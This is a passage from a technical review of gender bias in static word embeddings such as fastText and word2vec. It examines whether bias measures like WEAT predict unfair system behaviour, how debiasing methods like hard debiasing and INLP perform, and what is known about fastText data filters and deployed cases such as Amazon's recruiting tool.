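WEAT correlated strongly with the gaps in pronoun resolution for both fastText and word2vec when it was computed with task words. No correlation was significant for either embedding with the original lists, so the study did not reproduce the moderate correlation that Goldfarb-Tarrant et al. had found for word2vec. The reason is unclear because the two studies differ in several details, including the size of the Wikipedia text (3.1 billion words compared with 440 million).

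The classifier measure predicted bias in the system less well than WEAT did. One reason may be that, for pronouns, it learns from only four words. Katô and Miyao also warn that versions with nearly the same classifier score could have very different gaps.

### Why matching the words did not help with hate speech

Choosing words from the tweets did little to make bias in the vectors predict bias in hate speech detection. Only one of the 48 gender correlations for that task was significant (0.33, for word2vec), and chance alone would produce about two.

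Katô and Miyao expected precision and recall to move in opposite directions. If hateful words lie closer to male words, a detector should flag more tweets about men. Recall for men would rise because the detector would catch more of the real hate speech, but precision would fall because it would also produce more false alarms. With task words, the correlations have the expected signs in both embeddings but are too small to be useful.

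They suggest that the two tasks depend on word associations to different degrees. To resolve a WinoBias sentence without grammatical clues, a system has to decide which of two jobs goes with "she", and WEAT measures almost the same association in the vectors. A tweet can contain a hateful word without being hate speech, so a detector has to take the rest of the text into account, which it learns to do from the labelled tweets. The word lists also matched hate speech detection less closely. The harmless words included "long", "top" and "national", which have no obvious connection with how people write about women or men.

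### How much the high correlations prove

The 0.91 for fastText shows that a WEAT score can track a system's behaviour. It doesn't show that choosing the right words for the test is enough, because Katô and Miyao changed both the test words and the set of vectors they altered. They had altered the vectors of the WinoBias occupations and similar words when they measured bias with those occupations, but the vectors of the words in the career, maths and arts lists when they measured it with those lists.

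The strong correlation therefore comes from an experiment in which the researchers moved occupation words such as "carpenter" and "receptionist" toward or away from the pronouns, measured the distances they had changed, and ran a system that relies on those distances. In the other experiment, the occupation words may hardly have moved. The gaps would then have varied mostly by chance, and no word list could have predicted them. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to alter the occupation words and measure with the career–family list, then alter the career–family words and measure with the occupations.

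The alterations also covered a much wider range of bias than a programmer would find among ordinary embeddings. At one extreme, Katô and Miyao deleted every sentence that matched a stereotype on their lists. A wide range makes a correlation look stronger. Squaring 0.91 gives 0.83, so WEAT accounts for roughly 83% of the variation in the gap and other causes for 17%. Suppose the scores were only a quarter as spread out and the other causes stayed the same. The variation due to WEAT would shrink by a factor of 16, from 0.83 to 0.052, and the correlation would be

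√(0.052 / (0.052 + 0.17)) = 0.48

This original calculation treats the rank correlation as an ordinary correlation. It suggests that a measure can look excellent on deliberately distorted vectors but still be a mediocre guide for choosing between two published sets of vectors.

A system can also be biased when its word vectors have a WEAT score of zero. In the word2vec results, the system still had an F1 gap of about 0.1 at that score, probably partly because the OntoNotes training documents are male-dominated.

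The two studies are compatible. An intrinsic measure can predict a gap when it uses the same words as the system and the system's decision depends mainly on how close those words' vectors are. When either condition fails, the evidence on static embeddings gives no reason to expect a relationship.

### Newer language models

Studies of contextual models such as BERT have mostly found similar results. *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making* (2025) describes the findings as mixed, and *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers* (2021) concludes that existing intrinsic measures do not correlate with unfair allocation.

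*On the Intrinsic and Extrinsic Fairness Evaluation Metrics for Contextualized Language Representations* (Cao, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2022) compared 19 models. For gender, the correlations between two intrinsic measures and four measures of toxicity or sentiment in systems ranged from −0.28 to 0.54. When the researchers replaced the pleasant and unpleasant words in one intrinsic test with toxic and non-toxic words from a toxicity detection dataset, its correlation with toxicity in text the models wrote rose from 0.21 to 0.91. Its correlations with two tests of toxicity detection were only 0.04 and 0.17. As with static embeddings, better-matched words helped in one task but did little for detecting abuse.

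How well bias in the vectors predicts bias in the system also depends on how the vector bias is measured. In *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters*, Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov (2022) trained versions of one language model on differently balanced data and measured how easily a classifier could extract gender from the model's internal vectors. This measure accounted for 82% of the variation in the gap on WinoBias, compared with 25% for an adaptation of WEAT. It may have done better partly because they applied it to the WinoBias sentences themselves.

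For predicting occupations from biographies, neither measure explained more than about 5% of the variation in the recall gap. Extractable gender explained as much as 45% after Orgad and colleagues retrained only the model's final layer on the original, unbalanced biographies. Training on balanced data had made that layer use gender less, even though the vectors beneath it still contained gender information.

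In *On the Independence of Association Bias and Empirical Fairness in Language Models*, Cabello, Jørgensen and Søgaard (2023) studied 13 models and found no link between a model's gender associations and whether it works equally well for the women and men who use it. To explain why, they imagine a population in which southerners often use the word "northern" in complaints. Removing the word's negative association makes a sentiment classifier less accurate on southerners' text and doesn't help northerners, who never use the word. Similarly, changing how a model represents "woman" need not make it work better for women. Their result concerns text written by women and men, whereas Goldfarb-Tarrant and her co-authors tested text about them.

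The clearest disagreement comes from *Bias after Prompting* (Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues, 2025). It measures how much more often a model picks an occupation when the sentence uses "he" than when it uses "she", both before and after instructions and examples are added to the input. For each of four models, the two sets of results correlated at 0.94 or more across the 40 WinoBias occupations. But the paper's "intrinsic" measure is already based on the model's choices, not on distances between vectors. The correlation therefore shows that a model's stereotypes about particular jobs persist when the prompt changes, but not that the geometry of the vectors predicts those stereotypes.

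A test closer to real decisions found no reliable link between measured bias and biased decisions, though it concerned social class, not gender. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, 2026) asked eight recent models to guess the status of people with certain Chilean surnames, then to score otherwise identical applications under those names. Most models strongly associated some surnames with high status, but the names hardly changed the scores. Across the models, the strength of the association had a correlation of only 0.20 with the names' effect on scores (p = 0.63), though eight models are too few to rule out a relationship.

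Bias may also be easier to detect in artificial tests than in practice. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) reports detection scores of 1.0 (perfect) on counterfactual examples but 0.55 to 0.75 on realistic text. Guessing would score 0.5. The paper proposes this gap as one reason why intrinsic measures match deployed behaviour poorly.

### Reading a vocabulary-wide share as a forecast

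None of these studies tested whether the share of male-leaning words predicts a gap in a system. They tested WEAT and similar measures, which use chosen topics and account for the size of each association. The share counts every male-leaning word equally, whatever its topic or the size of its association, so there is less reason to expect it to predict a gap on a particular task.

Suppose "carpenter" leans male by 0.04 and "receptionist" leans female by 0.04. If the two words swapped scores, the share of male-leaning words would stay the same, but a system that relied on them would now associate carpenters with women. If every word in the vocabulary moved 0.02 toward male, the share could rise sharply, but the two jobs' scores would still be 0.08 apart.

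The second change might not affect a trained classifier. In the earlier surgeon example, adding the same amount to every word's gender number would change every biography's average equally, so training could cancel it by choosing a different constant. The share therefore changes with a shift that training can cancel, but doesn't change with an exchange that could reverse the system's errors.

The 65% for fastText's most common words therefore cannot be used to estimate how many more mistakes a CV-ranking program would make about women than about men, or even to predict whether it would make more. Likewise, a program built on an embedding with equal numbers of male-leaning and female-leaning words could still have a large gap between its error rates for women and men.

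Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues advise developers to test the complete system or to find a combination of word list, embedding and task for which an intrinsic measure is known to predict the system's bias. The second option saves little work, since finding such a combination also requires building and testing systems. If no system exists yet, a WEAT score computed with words from the intended task is more relevant than a count over the whole vocabulary, especially when the task depends on matching individual words.

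The recruitment study already has gender gaps for nine embeddings on the same CVs, so researchers would only need to compute the share of male-leaning words in each to see whether the embeddings with larger male majorities also missed more of the best women. Nine embeddings are too few to settle the question, but this would be the first direct comparison of the two figures.

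## Whether removing gender from the vectors makes systems fairer

If gender association in the vectors causes unequal treatment, removing it, which researchers call debiasing, should narrow the gap between a system's results for women and for men. If the gap stays, the result is hard to interpret, because the vectors may not have caused the gap or the method may have left some of the association in them.

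### Subtracting the gender direction

The best-known method is the hard debiasing of Bolukbasi and colleagues. It starts from their gender direction g, computed from pairs such as "she" and "he". For every word that isn't gendered by definition, the algorithm subtracts the part of the vector that lies along g and scales the rest back to length one. They call this step neutralising:

w′ = [w − (w · g) g] / ‖w − (w · g) g‖

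Suppose each word has two numbers, with "she" at (0.96, 0.28), "he" at (0, −1) and "nurse" at (1, 0). The difference between "she" and "he" is (0.96, 1.28), which gives g = (0.6, 0.8) when scaled to length one. The component of "nurse" along g is 1 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 0.6, so the algorithm subtracts 0.6 × (0.6, 0.8):

(1, 0) − (0.36, 0.48) = (0.64, −0.48)

This remainder has a length of 0.8, and dividing it by 0.8 gives (0.8, −0.6). "Nurse" used to have a cosine of 0.96 with "she" and 0 with "he", and now has a cosine of 0.6 with both.

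In this example, "she" and "he" differ only along g, but real pairs also differ in other ways. "Babysit" is much closer to "grandmother" than to "grandfather", and the gender direction accounts for only part of the gap. A second step, equalising, gives the two words in a pair the same vector except for gender and places them at equal distances on either side of neutral. Every neutralised word is then equally similar to both. Equalising also removes some useful distinctions, such as the legal sense of "grandfather" in "to grandfather a regulation".

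Bolukbasi and colleagues also tried a soft version, which shrinks the gender components of neutral words while trying to preserve the similarities between all words. It removed fewer stereotypes than the hard version.

Both versions of the algorithm need a list of gendered words to leave unchanged. The researchers picked 218 such words using dictionary definitions, then trained a classifier that extended the list to 6,449 of the 3 million entries. The classifier's F-score in cross-validation was only 0.63 out of 1, so the algorithm probably neutralises some words that are gendered by definition.

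Crowd workers judged 19% of the top 150 she–he analogies to be stereotypes before hard debiasing and 6% afterwards. The completion of "he is to doctor as she is to …" changed from "nurse" to "physician". Scores on three standard tests of embedding quality changed by 0.4 points or less. According to the abstract, applications can use the resulting vectors without amplifying gender bias, but the paper tests no application.

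### What hard debiasing leaves behind

Equalising makes a neutral word equally similar to "she" and "he", so a measure based on such pairs can't show whether any gender remains. In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) instead examined where the supposedly neutral words sit relative to one another. They tested the hard-debiased word2vec vectors and a variant of GloVe whose training pushes gender into the last number of each vector, which users can drop.

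They left out words gendered by definition and took the 500 most female-leaning and 500 most male-leaning of the rest. An algorithm that knew nothing about gender then sorted these words into two clusters. In a second test, a classifier learned from 1,000 strongly leaning words and had to guess the original lean of 4,000 others:

| Test | word2vec, original | word2vec, hard-debiased | GloVe, original | GloVe, gender-neutral |
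|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words whose cluster matched their original lean | 99.9% | 92.5% | 100% | 85.6% |
| Words whose original lean the classifier recovered | 98.3% | 88.9% | 98.7% | 96.5% |

After the gender direction g is removed, "nurse" is no longer closer to female words such as "she" than to male words, but it is still close to "receptionist" and "caregiver". The removal barely changes which words are neighbours because gender contributes so little to their similarity. When vectors have length one, it contributes (w · g)(v · g) to the similarity of words w and v. The occupations in the Google News vectors have an average component of 0.08 along g, so gender adds only 0.0064 to the similarity of two words with that component (original calculation).

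The choice of gender direction also matters. Gonen and Goldberg repeated the career–family test with first names on the hard-debiased vectors and still found a highly significant association. *Attenuating Bias in Word Vectors* (2019) computed one gender direction from names and another from gendered words, and the two had an inner product of 0.809. If both have length one, removing the part of the name direction that lies along the gendered-word direction leaves 59% of its length (original calculation).

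The clusters overstate the problem in one respect, because some words would separate by subject even if the vectors held no trace of gender. The female words include "bra" and "breastfeeding", and the male words include "teammates" and "knee_surgery". A classifier can still penalise female job applicants through any subject that appears mostly in women's CVs. But these differences in subject limit what debiasing can achieve, because an embedding that no longer separated childcare from sport would be of little use.

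### Removing every direction a classifier can find

Ravfogel and colleagues designed iterative nullspace projection (INLP) as a response. Instead of choosing the gender direction by hand, they train a linear classifier to tell female-leaning from male-leaning words. The classifier's weights define a direction u, and they subtract each vector's component along it:

x′ = x − (x · u) u

Every word now scores zero on that classifier, so it can no longer detect gender. A new classifier can usually still detect some gender from other directions in the vectors, so they train one, subtract its direction too, and repeat until no linear classifier does better than guessing.

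On GloVe, 35 rounds of removing learned gender directions reduced a linear classifier's accuracy from 100% to 49.3%, about chance. Ten rounds reduced it to 54.4%, while removing ten hand-picked directions, such as "woman" minus "man", reduced it only to 80.7%. Klein, Manna and Vanmassenhove (2026), in *Is She Even Relevant?*, also found gender spread over several dimensions in a Dutch language model.

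INLP broke up the clusters found by Gonen and Goldberg almost completely, and the WEAT results with first names were no longer significant. But a small neural network, which can learn curved boundaries, still recovered a word's original gender lean with 85.0% accuracy. Occupations also kept many of their old neighbours. The correlation between an occupation's original lean and the share of its neighbours with the same lean fell only from 0.852 to 0.734. Ravfogel and colleagues point out that "chemist" may stay near other science words simply because it is a science word.

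Later methods address different weaknesses of INLP. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) reports that one well-chosen subtraction hides gender from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP and disturbs the other words less, though INLP gave better WEAT scores. *Shielded Representations* (2023) replaces the linear classifiers with neural networks to remove gender information that INLP misses.

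### Pronouns

Working out whom a pronoun refers to is the task where debiased vectors have helped most. Zhao and colleagues retrained their neural network with hard-debiased vectors, with a gender-swapped copy of the training documents, and with both. They first replaced names with codes, because a simple swap would otherwise produce sentences like "John went to her house". The gaps below are between stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences in the development half of WinoBias:

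| Version of the network | Gap without grammatical clues | Gap with grammatical clues |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 26.6 | 13.5 |
| Names replaced | 21.3 | 16.1 |
| Names replaced, debiased vectors | 7.9 | 0.9 |
| Names replaced, gender-swapped copy added | 5.9 | 2.8 |
| All three changes | 1.1 | 2.1 |

After the names were gone, changing the vectors alone removed almost two thirds of the remaining gap on the harder sentences, so gender in the vectors probably accounted for much of it. Swapping the training text reduced the gap slightly more on these sentences and slightly less on the easier ones.

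With all three changes, the network's score fell from 76.0 to 63.9 on stereotypical sentences and rose from 49.4 to 62.8 on anti-stereotypical ones, so its overall performance on these harder sentences barely changed. It had lost the shortcut of guessing by stereotype, which gave the right answer half the time. On ordinary documents, where the shortcut matters less, its score fell only from 67.7 to 66.3.

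In the Berkeley system, which uses noun counts instead of word vectors, balancing those counts reduced the gap on the harder sentences from 9.1 to 0.2, while swapping the training text reduced it only to 7.7. So whether the ready-made resource or the training text matters more depends on the system.

Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues did not use hard debiasing. They expected it to change WEAT scores without changing a system's bias, because it leaves a word's neighbours in place. The pronoun results don't fit that expectation, probably because in WinoBias a system has to match a pronoun with an occupation. Hard debiasing changes the similarity between those two words, which matters more for this task than their neighbours do.

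### Occupations

Predicting an occupation from a biography gave the opposite result. Prost and colleagues trained a neural network on the biographies collected by De-Arteaga and her co-authors, starting from GloVe vectors that stayed fixed during training. They compared hard debiasing with removing gendered words from the text and with a "strong" version of debiasing that neutralises every word, including "he" and "she". After each run, they also tested how well a separate classifier could predict the person's gender from the network's internal summary of the biography:

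| Input | Accuracy | Average gap in recall | Gender predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original vectors | 81.8% | 0.091 | 86% |
| Hard debiasing | 80.7% | 0.119 | 88% |
| Gendered words removed from text | 80.4% | 0.070 | 68% |
| Strong debiasing | 81.7% | 0.069 | 66% |

Hard debiasing widened the gap by about 30%. Prost and colleagues attribute this to the gendered words, such as "he" and "she", that the method leaves unchanged. About 95% of the words in a biography are neutral, and their small gender components vary a great deal between biographies, which partly hides the signal from the gendered words. Hard debiasing removes the gender components of the neutral words but keeps those of the gendered ones, so the signal becomes easier to detect.

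For example, suppose a biography has one pronoun with a gender component of +0.5 or −0.5 and 19 neutral words whose components vary independently around zero with a standard deviation of 0.1. The sum of the neutral components then has a standard deviation of √19 × 0.1, or about 0.44. If that sum follows a bell curve, it will outweigh the pronoun and give the biography's total the wrong sign about one time in eight. Setting the neutral components to zero prevents these errors because only the pronoun then contributes to the total.

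Strong debiasing avoids this problem because neutralising and equalising together give "he" and "she" the same vector. The network can no longer distinguish the two words but can still detect that the sentence contains a pronoun, which may be why accuracy fell less than when the words were removed. Both steps are necessary. Neutralising every word without equalising the pairs increased the gap to 0.103, and equalising alone reduced it to 0.080.

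In all four versions, the gap was larger when gender was easier to predict. So this experiment also supports the claim that gender information in the vectors contributes to unequal recall, even though the standard remedy failed. That contribution seems roughly limited, since strong debiasing removed only about a quarter of the gap. The paper reports a single set of figures with no measure of variation between training runs, so the small differences may not be reliable.

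For fastText, the best evidence on predicting occupations from biographies comes from Ravfogel and colleagues. They added up the fastText vectors of each biography's words and applied INLP to the sum, rather than to the individual word vectors, using each person's known gender. They then retrained the occupation classifier on the result. The average gap in recall between men and women fell from 0.184 to 0.089, and its correlation with the share of women in each occupation fell from 0.90 to 0.43.

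Accuracy also fell, from 78.1% to 73.0%. INLP subtracted 150 directions, which is half of them if the vectors had the usual 300 numbers, so some information about occupations probably went too. With a bag of words, the gap narrowed from 0.203 to 0.124 while accuracy rose slightly. That input contains no pretrained vectors, so the method also removes gender patterns that come from the biographies themselves. (These gaps are root mean squares and can't be compared directly with the plain averages of Prost and colleagues.)

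### Translation

English "friend" can be "amigo" or "amiga" in Spanish, so a translator has to work out the friend's gender. Escudé Font and Costa-jussà (2019) tested whether translation systems could do this in *Equalizing Gender Bias in Neural Machine Translation with Word Embeddings Techniques*, with sentences such as "I've known Mary for a long time, my friend works as an accounting clerk". They trained the systems with ordinary, hard-debiased and gender-neutral GloVe vectors, which they placed in the encoder (the part that reads English), the decoder (the part that writes Spanish) or both.

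All the systems translated "friend" correctly in nearly every sentence about "him" or "John". For "Mary", a system without pretrained vectors chose "amiga" 69.5% of the time. The others varied enormously:

| Starting vectors | Encoder only | Decoder only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 0% | 4% | 90% |
| Hard-debiased GloVe | 99.5% | 0% | 100% |
| Gender-neutral GloVe | 8% | 52% | 56% |

Escudé Font and Costa-jussà emphasise the hard-debiased vectors' score of 100%, which is 10 points above ordinary GloVe and 30 above the system without pretrained vectors. But those vectors scored 0% when only the decoder used them, and the gender-neutral vectors did worse than ordinary GloVe when both the encoder and the decoder used them. Which parts of the system used the vectors affected the score more than whether the vectors had been debiased. Such large swings also suggest that a second training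 run might give quite different figures.

Training continued to change the vectors, so a system could relearn the associations that debiasing had removed. Nine of the ten systems wrote the masculine "mecánico" for a woman who works as a refrigeration mechanic, even when they had correctly translated "friend" as "amiga". *Mitigating Gender Bias in Machine Translation through Adversarial Learning* (2022) describes the improvement as limited to some examples.

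Overall translation quality hardly changed. The system without pretrained vectors scored 29.8 on BLEU, which compares a translation with a human one, and the system with hard-debiased vectors in both parts scored 30.0.

### fastText and its unedited subwords

Hard debiasing modifies word vectors after training, so it can be applied to fastText as easily as to word2vec or GloVe. Fersini, Candelieri and Pastore (2023), in *On the Generalization of Projection-Based Gender Debiasing in Word Embedding*, tested hard and soft debiasing on all three. Their fastText vectors were trained on Wikipedia and news, not Common Crawl. In fastText, hard debiasing reduced the WEAT score for science and arts from 0.89 to 0.09, and soft debiasing reduced it to 0.29.

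Since Fersini and colleagues used pronouns as the gender words, and hard debiasing makes neutral words equally similar to "he" and "she", scores near zero were to be expected. They also ran an analogy test, in which the vectors have to pick the pair of words most like "he" and "she" from four candidates. One pair is gendered by definition, one is a stereotype such as "doctor" and "nurse", and two have nothing to do with gender:

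| Embedding | Definitional pair: before | after | Stereotyped pair: before | after | Unrelated pair: before | after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| word2vec | 82.6% | 79.5% | 13.4% | 11.6% | 3.9% | 8.9% |
| fastText | 91.1% | 82.0% | 6.5% | 6.1% | 2.3% | 11.9% |
| GloVe | 83.5% | 80.9% | 11.5% | 7.9% | 5.0% | 11.1% |

On this test, hard debiasing did fastText more harm than good. Stereotyped choices barely decreased, while unrelated ones became five times as common. This may be because the algorithm neutralised some definitional words that were missing from its list, so pairs of these words no longer resembled "he" and "she". The study did not test whether any version made a complete system fairer.

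The choice of gender words also affects the outcome. *Conceptor Debiasing of Word Representations Evaluated on WEAT* (2019) used proper nouns to define gender. With those words, the method of Bolukbasi and colleagues lowered the science and arts score in fastText only from 1.48 to 0.85, but in GloVe it overshot zero, moving the score from 1.34 to −0.48.

fastText has a further difficulty because it can build new words from subwords. If a programmer debiases the table but not the pieces, words outside the table still come from unedited parts. The following is reasoning from how fastText works, not a measured result.

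In fastText, a word's component along the gender direction g is the sum of its pieces' components. Suppose the shorter pieces of "receptionist" contribute 0.25 and the whole-word piece contributes 0.05. Debiasing the table of word vectors changes the total from 0.30 to zero. But the misspelling "receptionnist" isn't in the table, so fastText builds its vector from pieces, most of which also occur in "receptionist", and its component could still be around 0.2. A CV-ranking program would then treat the misspelled word as female even though it treats the correctly spelled one as neutral.

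Subtracting g from every piece would solve this, but the edit couldn't exempt words that are gendered by definition, because "female" and "male" share most of their pieces. It would neutralise every word without equalising any pairs, and that version widened the gap in the GloVe experiment of Prost and colleagues. *The Geometry of Distributed Representations for Better Alignment* (2020) describes a comparable edit to the language model BERT, which subtracts the he–she direction from the vectors of its word pieces.

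A simpler remedy is to let fastText build the new word's vector first and then subtract its gender component. The program would still need a rule for recognising new words that are gendered by definition, such as "stepgrandmother". The problem doesn't arise with a plain table of word vectors, because a word outside the table has no vector. The problem matters most in languages with many word forms, where more words are missing from the table.

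### Vectors, task data or classifier

Editing the vectors is practical because one edited table can serve many systems, and nobody needs to know the gender of the people in the task data. In tests by Prost and colleagues, strong debiasing lowered accuracy by only 0.1 points. But standard debiasing widened the gender gaps in their results, so the benefit to any given system is uncertain until someone tests it.

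Editing the vectors also can't correct what the classifier learns from its own labels. In *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) tested this with RoBERTa, a newer language model, on biographies without pronouns. No matter how strongly they debiased the model beforehand, male surgeons were still about 1.3 times as likely as female surgeons to be recognised as surgeons by the finished classifier. A model that started from random values, with nothing learned from other text, had nearly the same pattern of gender gaps across occupations (a correlation of 0.93).

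The share of women among an occupation's biographies predicted the gaps much better than the bias in the original model did. But when Steed and colleagues balanced the task data so that each occupation had equal numbers of women and men, the gaps barely changed. One possible reason is that women's and men's biographies still describe the same job in different words.

Zhao and colleagues swapped genders, which is a more thorough change than balancing the numbers. Every sentence appears in both a male and a female version, so the rest of the sentence no longer predicts gender. This may be why swapping worked for pronouns when balancing did not work for biographies, though the tasks and models also differ. Swapping is much harder in languages such as Spanish, where nouns, articles and adjectives would all have to change.

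Results from RoBERTa may not fully apply to systems built on fastText. Steed and colleagues continued to train RoBERTa on the biographies, which could overwrite earlier debiasing. Static vectors often stay fixed, as they did in Prost and colleagues' experiment, so edits to them last. But *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2020) reports that a language model first trained to be less biased on one task can still be less biased after further training for other tasks.

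The third option is to change what the final classifier receives, as Ravfogel and colleagues did with INLP. This method acts on gender information from both the vectors and the task data, and it gave the largest proportional reduction for biographies. It requires gender labels for the people in the training data, which an employer may not have or be allowed to use. It also protects only against linear classifiers, and it can greatly reduce accuracy when gender and the labels are closely linked. In their experiment on race and sentiment, INLP reduced the gap in the most unbalanced condition from 0.45 to 0.15, but accuracy fell from 84% to 67%.

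## Where static embeddings are used now and what is known of harm in deployed systems

Debiasing static word embeddings has practical value only if people still build systems on them. Development of fastText has ended. The last official version dates from April 2020, and Meta archived the code on 19 March 2024, so anyone can still download it but nobody can change the official copy.

People still download static embedding software in large numbers. A prebuilt Python package of fastText had 2.87 million downloads in 30 days, according to pepy.tech's *fasttext-wheel* statistics page from June 2026. In September, pepy.tech's *gensim* page showed 3.19 million downloads of that toolkit, which trains and loads word2vec and fastText vectors. PyPI Stats' *Best Alternatives to fasttext* lists an unofficial version of fastText fixed to work with newer Python software.

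Downloads are a poor measure of use. The Python Packaging User Guide's *Analyzing PyPI package downloads* calls such counts "highly inaccurate", partly because of copying between servers. The pepy.tech figures also include automated software tests, which may download the same package repeatedly. The counts don't distinguish someone who loads the published vectors from someone who trains a classifier. data.code.gouv.fr's *Package Usage*, part of a French government inventory of public code, lists 12 projects that depend on fastText, including one that analyses scientific publications. No comparable list shows how many search engines or CV-ranking programs use static vectors.

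Static embeddings are still used partly because they are fast: a program only has to look up each word's vector and average the results. *SwiftEmbed* (2025), which describes a system for real-time applications, reports that transformers, the networks behind BERT and newer language models, can't respond within 5 milliseconds under heavy load without specialised hardware. Social scientists also use static embeddings to study the associations in a particular collection of text, because vectors trained on that collection record them. For some languages with little text, fastText's 157-language release is still one of the few options.

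### Static vectors made from newer models

Some programmers now use static vectors made with a transformer. *Static Word Embeddings for Sentence Semantic Representation* (2025) explains how one tool, Model2Vec, makes them. Model2Vec feeds each word in a vocabulary into a transformer on its own and stores the resulting vector. It then adjusts the stored vectors so that their average for a text is close to the transformer's vector for the whole text. *StaRSE* (2026), which presents a compact Russian model, also describes a method that averages a word's vectors over many sentences.

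Model2Vec produces small embedding tables. One has about 30,000 entries and takes up 32 MB, according to *SwiftEmbed*, whereas Facebook's 2 million English vectors need about 2.4 GB at four bytes per number (original calculation). In November 2026, pepy.tech showed 1.68 million downloads of *model2vec* over 30 days.

These tables work like fastText's, but their gender associations come largely from the transformer. The share of male-leaning words differs greatly between newer embedding models, so the fastText counts are no substitute for testing Model2Vec itself.

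### fastText as a filter for training text

Developers of large language models collect far more web pages than people could check, so they use classifiers that need little computing power to decide which ones to keep. *Data Caricatures* (2025) lists fastText classifiers that pick out English pages for the RefinedWeb collection, toxic text for Dolma and Wikipedia-like pages for RedPajama. *PARAM-1 BharatGen 2.9B Model* (2025) describes an Indian language model whose developers scored English and Indian-language documents with fastText and kept only the high-scoring ones.

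Such a classifier works like the one in the surgeon example, except that training changes the word vectors as well as the weights. fastText's classification mode normally starts with random vectors and adjusts them to fit the labelled examples. *DataComp-LM* (2024) labelled chosen reference texts as high quality and ordinary web pages as low quality. *GneissWeb* (2025) trained one of its filters on 400,000 documents, half labelled high quality and half low quality.

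This training doesn't use the published vectors, so a finding that 65% of their most common words lean male doesn't apply to the filters, even though both are called fastText.

The labelled examples can also cause problems. *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (2025) repeated the DataComp-LM method and found well-formed text at the very bottom of the quality ranking. The filter had probably learned to prefer questions and answers over formats such as news articles, because questions and answers were common among its high-quality examples. *Tahakom LLM Guidelines and Recipes* (2025) compared Arabic fastText filters trained on different examples. On one set of web pages, one filter performed poorly and another moderately well.

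The labelled examples can also introduce a gender gap, as they did in the abuse detectors that Park and colleagues trained starting from random vectors.

### Whether the filters remove text about women

Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, tested Dolma's toxicity filter, a fastText classifier trained on labelled online comments. They took five samples of about 103,000 documents from Common Crawl, identified the people named in them, and counted the mentions that each filter would remove. "Post-colonial" is their term for a group that includes minorities in Western countries, such as African Americans:

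| People mentioned | Mentions per sample | fastText toxicity filter | List of obscene words | Quality filter based on Wikipedia | Quality filter based on Reddit links |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Western men | 85,276 | 0.3% | 2.3% | 15.1% | 44.6% |
| Western women | 22,185 | 0.9% | 4.2% | 12.7% | 33.1% |
| Post-colonial men | 15,272 | 0.3% | 1.6% | 17.2% | 42.6% |
| Post-colonial women | 5,292 | 0.7% | 3.0% | 11.2% | 33.4% |

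The fastText filter removed mentions of women two to three times as often as mentions of men, but it removed so few mentions that women's share of the total would fall only from 21.5% to 21.4%. The quality filter based on Reddit links, which is not a fastText classifier, would raise that share to 24.7% (original calculations).

Part of the difference may come from what the pages are about. Across the toxicity filters and word lists combined, the occupation removed most often among Western women was pornographic actor. Stranisci and Hardmeier do not report occupations for the fastText filter alone, so it's unclear how much of that filter's gender difference would remain if the pages compared were on the same subject.

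A later study, *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026), appears to disagree, but both studies can be right. Among sentences that at least one of four filters had flagged, Dolma's fastText filter flagged 25.5% of those mentioning women and 23.5% of those mentioning men, and the paper reports no gender signal in that difference. The filter could still flag a larger share of all sentences about women. If, for example, the four filters together flagged 6% of all sentences about women and 3% of those about men, the fastText filter would flag 1.5% of all sentences about women and 0.7% of those about men.

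Two annotators also read 500 of the sentences and would have kept 88.5% of those the filters flagged. The fastText filter, for example, flagged one about how to examine a wart. The sample deliberately included many sentences on which the systems disagreed, so the filters' usual error rate may be lower.

No study seems to have measured whether fastText filters remove more text by women than by men. In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) tested ten filters on websites whose creators describe themselves, but they left out gender because few creators state it and guessing risks mistakes. When they removed the tenth of pages that fastText rated least English, they lost 21% of the pages in a topic they labelled "fashion, women". Many low-scoring pages of this kind just list products, so the result is weak evidence of how the filter treats female authors.

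### Amazon's recruiting tool

The most often cited case of harm from biased hiring software is a tool that Amazon began building in 2014. *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*, a Reuters article (Dastin, 2018), is based on accounts from five people familiar with the project. The tool gave job applicants one to five stars. It marked down CVs that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two women's colleges. It favoured verbs more common on male engineers' CVs, such as "executed" and "captured".

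Dastin describes 500 models for particular jobs and locations, which the team taught to recognise some 50,000 terms from past applicants' CVs. Most of those applicants were men. The article names no algorithm and does not mention word embeddings. The team could have used word2vec, which was public by then, but there is no evidence that it did. A model with a separate weight for each term could have learned to penalise "women's" without embeddings, much as the bag-of-words classifiers learned gender patterns from biographies. Goodman, in *Why Amazon's Automated Hiring Tool Discriminated Against Women*, a commentary for the American Civil Liberties Union, also attributes the bias to the CVs used for training.

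The effect on applicants is also uncertain, and Dastin's article identifies nobody who was denied a job because of the tool. Amazon said its recruiters never used it to evaluate candidates. Dastin's sources said recruiters looked at its recommendations but never relied on them alone, and Amazon did not dispute that they had looked. The tool often recommended unqualified people, almost at random, and Amazon had disbanded the team by early 2017.

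### Gendered translations

Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan gave a well-known example from Google Translate. Turkish uses the pronoun "o" for both "he" and "she", but the program translated "O bir doktor" as "He is a doctor" and "O bir hemşire" as "She is a nurse". This is better evidence of stereotyped output than a laboratory test because anyone could see it in a deployed product. But two sentences aren't enough to establish how often such translations occur or which component causes them.

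A published table of word vectors is unlikely to have caused these pronoun choices. Google was then replacing a system based on counts of translated phrases with a neural network that learns its own vectors from translated sentences. The English translation needs a pronoun, and training sentences in which most doctors are "he" are enough for the program to learn to use "he" for doctors. In Escudé Font and Costa-jussà's experiment, the system without pretrained vectors also made many gender errors.

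The harm in the Turkish example lies in how people are portrayed, because the program presents a stereotype to users as a translation. A wrong pronoun could also cause practical problems, for instance in a job reference, but the example includes no such case.

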